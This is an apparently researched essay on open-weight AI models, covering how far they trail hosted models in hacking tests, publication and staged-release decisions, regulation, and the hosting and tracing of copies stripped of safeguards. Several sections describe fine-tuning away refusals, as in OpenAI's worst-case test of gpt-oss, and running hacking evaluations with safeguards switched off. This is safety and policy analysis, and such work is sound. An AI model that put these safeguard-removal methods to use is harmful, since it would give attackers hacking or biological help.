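A newer version of the objection is that an earlier open-weight model, already on thousands of computers, could give the same help. This is often true, and it is a fair point about the marginal risk of one more release, but it doesn't justify the earlier release. It is also least convincing for a model with a capability that no previous open-weight model had, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

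### How far open models trail hosted ones

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding hosted models that earned a similar score earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

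| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
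| Three better-protected simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months, going by release dates |

The estimates are closer than they seem. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, when they were writing, to when hosted models were at GLM-5.3's level. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and counting from then would give a lag of only four to five months. Both methods are legitimate. Counting from the release shows how long defenders had before the ability became public. The lag to the current date is how far behind open-weight models are now, and it grows every month until a better one appears. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

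Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag in months stays the same. AISI concludes from the Kimi K3.1 Pro tests that the gap has broadly held, while the hacking ability that anyone can download has risen. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI reports that, at the developers' advertised prices in July, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

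The lag also gives a rough estimate of when open models might gain abilities that only hosted models have now. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network in the Kimi K3 test and, unlike that network, has no deliberately planted route in. AISI had switched off the newer models' safeguards against hacking, which are active for public users.

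Both models were available by the middle of November 2026. If an open-weight model follows four to seven months later, anyone could download a model with this ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027, or slightly sooner if we count from when the first of the two became available.

That is a forecast, and it could be wrong in either direction. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December one open-weight model had matched the newer Mythos 5, which makes a quick repetition more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. The developers who now publish their best weights could also stop, and the lag would then grow however good their unpublished models were.

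The lag gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws. Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

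Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week. Hospitals are slower, and one that needs seven months to replace a vulnerable system would take at least as long as the longest of these estimates.

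## How should anyone decide whether to publish a model's weights?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can withhold them and publish later. It therefore has to judge the benefits and dangers before publishing, including what other people could turn the model into.

This judgment became a public argument in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged the US government to support open weights instead. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

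### What people gain from published weights

Researchers can study a published model much more thoroughly than a hosted one, which its provider may change or withdraw during the study. With the weights, they can examine and alter the model's internal calculations, and give other scientists the same copy to check the result. Outsiders could test the defences against tampering only because they had the weights. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who is "very worried" that researchers could lose access to all the Chinese models.

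Privacy matters more to many businesses. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists regulated work, authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

Open weights also save money, because a business can use a small model for simple tasks and choose among competing inference providers. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customisable and perform nearly as well as the leading models. The companies it examined include Airbnb and DoorDash. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these two and a third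 company used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Competition also reduces the power of the few companies that train the best models. The signatories argue that customers of a hosted model can become locked in to one provider, and that when there are only a handful of providers, a failure at any one affects everyone. Something like this happened in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5's customers lost the model for nearly three weeks through no fault of their own.

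Nobody has a good estimate of what these benefits are worth. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite research that credits open-source software with about 2.2 per cent of national income in the long run, but note that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. Some of the letter's signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Still, the benefits to hospitals and researchers are real, and most don't require the most capable model available.

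The argument from national competition concerns who supplies the world's software. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* described a feedback loop in which Chinese laboratories publish cheap models, people adopt them widely, and this use helps the laboratories improve the next ones. Alibaba's Qwen models already had the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face. Many Americans conclude that the United States needs good open models of its own. That is a reason to publish some American models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe to publish. Chinese laboratories can also download American weights.

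### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

In 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was new, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that openness had served software well for thirty years. They recognised that it allows outside scrutiny, speeds up progress and spreads control. But they argued that the most capable AI models would be different, for four reasons:

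- Users can disable a model's safeguards and add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning.
- Publication teaches attackers about weaknesses they would not easily have found otherwise.
- Research into a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often not straightforward.
- Developers can't make sure that improvements reach everyone who has built something on the model.

Seger and colleagues expected that some future models would be too risky to publish, though some of these might become safe to publish once society was better prepared. They thought developers could get many of the benefits of publishing by giving researchers and auditors special access instead.

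The signatories of the 2026 letter agree that nobody can recall published weights, but they think openness may be one of the most important routes to safety because it lets many people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply that Anthropic accepts much of the case about access, competition and customers' control. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, but doubts that wide access to a powerful model necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon using widely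 available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Like the signatories, Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to hosted models and competes with the developers of open ones.

Both sides generalise too much, because the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly they can use what they learn. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its code can release a fix within days, although some customers will be slow to install it. A health ministry that learns of a new way to make a virus spread can't vaccinate everyone that quickly. The case for openness is therefore stronger for moderately capable coding models than for models that can guide someone through work on dangerous viruses. Defenders also don't always need published weights. Anthropic gave them early hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, although this meant the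 company chose who counted as a defender.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February it published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

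Withholding a model works only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Public descriptions of GPT-2 made an equivalent fairly easy to build, and in August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, and could not reverse any of them. A small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, so months of harmless use can give false reassurance. In 2026, Mistral and Moonshot instead offered the full model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring a model's uses and effects at each stage before the final release.

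A simple calculation shows when a trial period is worth the delay. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that publication would then do, and *B* the benefit of publication. The trial costs *c* in delay. If the model is dangerous, the trial has a probability *d* of revealing this, and the developer then keeps the weights. Waiting does more good than publishing immediately when

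*qd*(*H* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *q* is 5 per cent, *H* is 100, *B* is 10 and *c* is 1. If the trial has an even chance of revealing the danger, the left side is 2.25 and the developer should wait. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the left side is 0.9 and the trial isn't worth running. A hosted trial may well reveal that users can get the model to help with fraud by prompting it. It reveals much less about what they could do by fine-tuning the weights, because they don't have the weights yet.

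### Keeping some control over a model that people download

Several designs fall between a hosted model and a fully published one. One is a split model, in which the developer publishes most of the layers and keeps the rest on a server. For each token, the user's computer does part of the calculation, sends the intermediate numbers to the server and waits for the result, so the developer can cut off an account, as with a hosted model.

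The waiting slows the model, adding 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer if each exchange takes 50 milliseconds. The hospital also loses some privacy, because the developer can learn about the text from the intermediate numbers. And a user who sees the inputs and outputs of the missing layers can try to train a replacement, which takes far less work than training a whole model. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid service for less than $20. A developer can make a replacement harder to train by keeping more layers, but that makes the model more like a hosted one.

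A developer could instead tie the model to certain hardware. It would encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved chips, which would decrypt them internally and refuse to run unapproved programs, including fine-tuning programs. People without such a chip couldn't use the model at all. Anyone who had one could attack it at home for as long as they liked, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips designed to protect them. A single successful attacker could publish the decrypted weights for everyone. The film industry protected DVDs in a similar way, giving decryption keys only to approved players, but programmers extracted a key from one of them in 1999.

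Encryption can also work without special chips. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, a method that might let people modify a model only if an authorised user supplies the key. This protects the weights against a thief who has the file but no key. It gives much less protection against a legitimate user, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before using them, and the user can then copy them from its memory. Özcan and colleagues describe this and similar safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding.

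Their more practical suggestions are to check who receives the weights or to let people work with a model without receiving them. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already give sensitive records only to approved researchers, and a developer could do the same with a model's weights. But a single approved person can leak the file, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. In a "sandbox", researchers run experiments on the model inside a controlled system and never hold the raw weights. This prevents a casual leak, but somebody has to pay for the computers and decide which experiments to allow.

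Each design gives the developer more control by taking some away from the user. A model that needs the developer's server, chip or permission to run is less private, and the developer can withdraw it. These designs suit a vetted scientist better than a business that wants open weights so that no supplier can withdraw them.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be harmful. It wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a "High" model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether publication would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. Many developers had only reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is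 weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone has altered it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a strong attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 800 times the $1,200 that Vonk gives for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web search, and separately in hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

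They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a leading hosted model that the company had rated below "High". For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With human experts | Above the expert level on written questions about biological threats; below it at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Not measured, though the researchers expected a professional to solve most of the tasks |
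| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests with an outside organisation | Worse on every test |
| With other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The outside organisation was SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On its tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that could also search the web.

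Fine-tuning gpt-oss helped much more in biology than in hacking. In biology, the model improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it used the web better. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and web searches gave it useful information for them only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

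An attacker can also try again after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of the hardest hacking challenges. They thought a well-funded group might accept that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws. On a live system, they thought the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed.

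OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### What such a test can miss

The test is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and the generous budget makes its result more convincing. But one team's failure to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody can. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small collections of training examples and gave the model only basic tools. They acknowledge that better tools, or further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more capable.

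Attackers also have more time. OpenAI had to finish testing before the release date with the methods available in 2025, while anyone with the weights can use methods invented later. A developer can allow for this by withholding models that come close to the danger level, not only those that reach it.

Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for making a weapon, which nobody would ask a volunteer to do. A high score may therefore exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory, and a low score may miss other ways the model helps. The testing overall covered only biology and hacking, so it gives no information about fraud or terrorist propaganda.

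OpenAI compared gpt-oss with competitors' models that it had not fine-tuned, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Such comparisons can also hide the cumulative harm of a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI also defined the danger levels, did most of the testing and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues, writing just before the release, called OpenAI's safety testing voluntary and pointed out that there was no common standard or outside oversight. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, in which outsiders receive the weights before publication and can fine-tune the model. It regards tests of how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model as crucial for any open-weight release.

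The developers of 2026's leading open models described their precautions less fully than OpenAI had. Z.ai's statements about GLM-5.3 and Mistral's about Large 4 don't make clear whether anyone tested the models before release by training them to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Repeating that test now could well give a different result. In 2025, no version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated network attack unaided, but a year later Kimi K3 completed one without any special training by the testers.

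### From monitoring to mandatory tests

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models and not to restrict them yet. Officials were to collect and assess evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was reasonable when the evidence of marginal risk was thin, but officials can apply what they learn only to later releases.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly if they demonstrate that it is safer. Most models could remain fully open. A model that exceeds a danger threshold but is valuable to science would go only to vetted researchers, and some future models might not qualify for any safe tier. They leave it to government AI institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set the thresholds.

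Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1 show why a common standard is needed. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Opus 4, which it hosted itself, might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better on general tests. Those tests don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but nobody had measured both models against the same threshold. The proposal's main difficulty is that a single country outside the scheme can make a model available to everyone.

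The EU AI Act, which is binding law, exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

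This threshold is easy to check but measures danger only roughly. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. A processor of that type performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed in a number format commonly used for training, which gives

2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model therefore probably falls below the threshold, even though OpenAI thought it needed a worst-case test. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only after someone notices the danger. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code focuses on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

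The White House has taken almost the opposite approach. An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

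Supporters of the exemption can argue that open models were less capable than the best hosted ones, and that heavy rules would hand the market to China. The first argument has weakened since August, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking tests. The exemption also puts scrutiny on the wrong models, since hosted models are the ones developers can still repair after release.

Amodei proposes mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants to use the results to determine whether open models pose more risk, instead of assuming they do. Mishcon de Reya also prefers rules based on ability and risk rather than on openness alone. It finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't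 stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced models. A fair test of both kinds of model would still have to include tampering with the open ones, because people will tamper with them.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice | Given in 2024 | Monitor them and be ready to act, but don't restrict them yet |
| EU AI Act | Law | Less paperwork for most; full safety duties for models with systemic risk |
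| Tiers from Özcan and colleagues | Proposed in 2025 | Openness depends on demonstrated safety |
| White House framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly exempt from vetting |
| Amodei's mandatory testing | Proposed in July 2026 | Required before release, as for closed models, if the model is capable enough |

### Would a ban or export controls work?

In July 2026, officials in Washington discussed limiting American access to Chinese models and placing export controls on weights. A ban on use by American companies would reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. It would do little against misuse because, as Amodei points out, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Law-abiding researchers and hospitals would lose access to weights that criminals could still download from another country.

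Export controls face the same difficulty once the files are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls in the wrong place achieve little. For example, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has kept publishing capable models despite being on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell it.

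Controls on advanced chips apply before anyone has trained the model. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions. Amodei supports chip controls mainly for military reasons, but he also expects them to slow the training of dangerous models that American law can't reach. The controls wouldn't affect chips that a company already owns, and each improvement in training methods lets the company do more with them.

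Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is another way around the chip controls. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's technology without permission. Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, a competitor can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities, and may then publish the weights of its own model. The open letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying.

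US law may also protect the publication of weights. Courts could treat weights as speech, which the First Amendment protects from most government restrictions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. A licensing law that ignored the issue might face years of litigation while developers kept publishing.

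Congress has mostly focused on competition and public information. In September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, called this a sign of anxiety about China's rise. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for American open weights, meaning protection from certain legal claims. This would encourage publication, but unless it depended on serious testing, it would also remove one of the few incentives to be careful.

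*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. The House committees' report of 20 November compares the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The committees warn that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because anyone can rename the model and build it into another product. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and working with allies on lasting rules.

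American and European rules can't determine what a Chinese laboratory publishes. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. China may also restrict access for its own reasons, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that it has considered doing so for overseas users of its most advanced models. That would keep future weights from criminals abroad more effectively than an American ban, but it would also deny them to the hospitals and researchers abroad who now rely on Chinese models.

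## What can be done once the weights are public?

Rules about publication have no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who edited the current version of the standard for encrypting web pages, thinks AI policy should start from this fact. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he argues that nobody can practically stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and that governments should concentrate on the effects of that misuse instead.

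### Rescorla's argument and its gaps

The argument has four steps:

1. Open-weight models are already capable enough for many kinds of misuse, including hacking and convincing fakes.
2. Users can leave out the filters and remove the refusals with little loss of ability.
3. Stronger safeguards in future models won't change the models that are already public. A model that seems safe at release may also become easier to tamper with as people invent new methods.
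4. A well-funded attacker will therefore have a usable model. At best, safeguards force that attacker to pay for computers and accept slightly worse results than the leading hosted models give.

Experiments on tampering and hacking support most of this, but the conclusion applies only to sophisticated users, and many people who misuse AI are not sophisticated. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate will probably use whichever app is easiest to find. Rescorla allows for this and recommends that the large AI services and social networks refuse to make or spread such images, because the extra difficulty could significantly reduce their number.

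The argument also depends on the abilities already being public. If no open-weight model can yet guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, withholding the first model that can would still prevent harm.

The largest problem with relying on defences outside the model is that some harms have no good defence there. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, but once a generated sexual image of a pupil has spread around a school, deleting it doesn't undo the harm. Such images are also hard to find, because platforms usually detect child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of images that investigators have already confirmed, and a newly generated image isn't in it. Vaccines against a new virus would also come too late for many people.

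Several companies usually stand between a stripped model and a victim, and each can do something different.

| What happens | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads a stripped model | Hosting platforms | Remove it, make it harder to find or restrict downloads |
| Someone runs it | Inference providers and companies that rent out computers | Refuse to run it, check who the customer is or close the account |
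| Someone builds a harmful app on it | Regulators, app stores and payment companies | Ban the app or cut off its income |
| Someone contacts a victim or orders materials | Phone companies, social networks and DNA suppliers | Verify the caller, take down the content or refuse the order |
| The attack reaches its target | Software makers, banks and employers | Repair the flaw or check before paying |

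A criminal who strips a model at home and uses it there never deals with anyone in the first three rows.

### Removing stripped models from hosting platforms

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 of them were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. That is only about 0.2 per cent of the total, though the count misses any stripped model that its uploader didn't label.

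Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or generate malicious code. A stripped model isn't necessarily designed for any of these, since its owner may just want to write violent fiction. In early October Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other stripped models by the same uploader, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

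If the difference was the name, the rule is easy to evade, because an uploader can choose a less revealing one. The software platform GitHub bans projects for making sexual images of people without their consent under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, and judges each project by evidence including its configuration, marketing, documentation and links. Under *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub assumes that security researchers have good intentions, and it restricts material with both good and bad uses only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. That works tolerably for a program that exploits one flaw, because the program becomes less useful once people install the repair, but a stripped model can go on to find other flaws.

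A better test would consider both what a model can do and how readily it does it. A stripped copy of a small model that writes fiction could stay public, while a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 might be available only to people who have shown they do authorised security work. Hugging Face already has most of the tools for this. When its community flags a model as high risk, the company says it considers making the model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, restricting downloads or disabling access. It also reserves the right to act beyond the categories in its policy, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

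Enforcing existing rules would also help. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names. The models break one of the platform's rules, and finding them takes little more than a search.

Taking down unrestricted models also deprives defenders of a useful tool. A Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), describes experts' disagreement over whether such models should be freely available. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks free distribution is clearly risky but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, doesn't think the benefits justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research explained how refusal works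 inside a model, wants something between giving developers complete control and removing nearly every limit.

The chip company Nvidia may soon make these decisions. On 3 September its chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, and listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could improve. Nvidia can easily afford more moderators. But it sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has little commercial reason to be strict unless models stripped of their safeguards damage its reputation.

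### How much does removal achieve?

The best evidence comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform for sharing them, banned models that recreate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that it had deleted at least 50,000. By July users had put more than 5,000 of these on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them.

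About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on that one site. The loss to users was probably smaller than this suggests, because people are likely to save the models they use most. Still, the ban made the models harder to find for anyone who hadn't heard about the new copies.

Hugging Face could have caught many of the copies automatically. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and two different files are practically certain to have different hashes. The Zurich researchers had the hashes of the deleted models, and a platform could compare every upload with such a list. This works only for exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

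Some enthusiasts are already keeping copies of open-weight models in case the originals are removed. PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a private network of people who do this. New members have to apply or be invited. At the end of November 2026 the network's catalogue was tiny beside the 6,500, with 33 entries, 23 of them stripped models. All the originals were still on Hugging Face.

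Removing stripped models from a popular website stops people who would search for them there, but not someone who already has a copy, knows where to ask for one or can strip a model's safeguards themselves. Woodward calls the public collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys", and distinguishes criminals who strip a model themselves from a website that supplies everyone.

### Refusing to run them

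Someone who wants to use a stripped copy of a trillion-weight model will usually have to rent a machine or pay an inference provider.

An inference provider that chooses which models to offer can exclude models whose safeguards have been removed. A company that rents out whole computers can do less, because it normally doesn't look at what its customers run. Many honest customers insist on this privacy. A hospital, for example, wouldn't rent a machine for its patients' notes if the owner could read them.

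A company that rents out computing power could still check who its largest customers are without reading their data. In 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, but the rule never took effect. It would also have missed most misuse of open-weight models, because running a finished model or removing its safeguards takes far less computing than training one.

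These checks would stop a fraudster who wants to use a large model but has little money and no hardware. They wouldn't affect small models, or a criminal group with its own machines. They also depend on nearly every provider taking part, because one company in a country that doesn't object could run a model stripped of its safeguards for anyone with an account, including people who couldn't run it themselves.

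Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosting companies are the right ones to regulate, but the order would select models by country of origin. It would therefore cover a hospital's unmodified copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro but not a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards removed.

### Tracing a model to its source

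Uploaders rename models, combine them and build them into other products, so a platform or the police may not know which model they are dealing with. Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to find out.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. In the simplest kind, the program that runs the model slightly favours certain words so that a detector can later recognise the text. A user with a private copy can switch this off. A stronger kind is built into the weights. The developer might train the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern to the weights that only the developer knows how to detect.

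An ancestry test needs no preparation by the developer. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models have dissimilar weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a stripped copy still closely resembles the original. A statistical test can show whether the resemblance is too strong to be chance.

Comparing two models this way takes little compute, but comparing every pair among three million models would take about 4.5 trillion tests. Casper and colleagues say that continuous tracking of a whole platform is beyond current methods. A hosting platform that only wanted to recognise copies of, say, the 50 most dangerous models would need just 50 tests for each new upload.

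Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compressing a model or merging it with another can make current watermarks undetectable. Ancestry tests have trouble with merged models, which have several parents, and with models trained on another model's outputs, which may share none of its weights. Someone can also deliberately alter the weights to hide a model's origin. The tests are sometimes wrong, so a platform that deletes whatever they flag will delete some models by mistake.

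Even a correct tracing result has limited use. It identifies the original model but doesn't show whether anyone has removed the refusals, so the platform has to test for that separately. Most of the tests also need the model's weights, which a fraud victim doesn't have if all they received was a letter. Tracing therefore helps platforms catch careless uploaders and helps police examine computers they have already seized, but it doesn't help with private copies that nobody has found.

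Developers have publicly shown little interest in either method. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and for several image and video generators, and found no mention of either.

### Laws on harmful apps and services

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of the AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

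A law like this works best against a business, which needs customers to be able to find it and pay it. It also works against a large service that has been careless. Rescorla describes how X's users could ask its built-in Grok image generator to undress people in photographs posted there, and did so on a large scale. One company controlled that tool and could have restricted it for everybody. Software can already recognise nudity, so a hosted service can block nearly all explicit images. Allowing some and refusing others is much harder, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, or whether they are 17 or 18.

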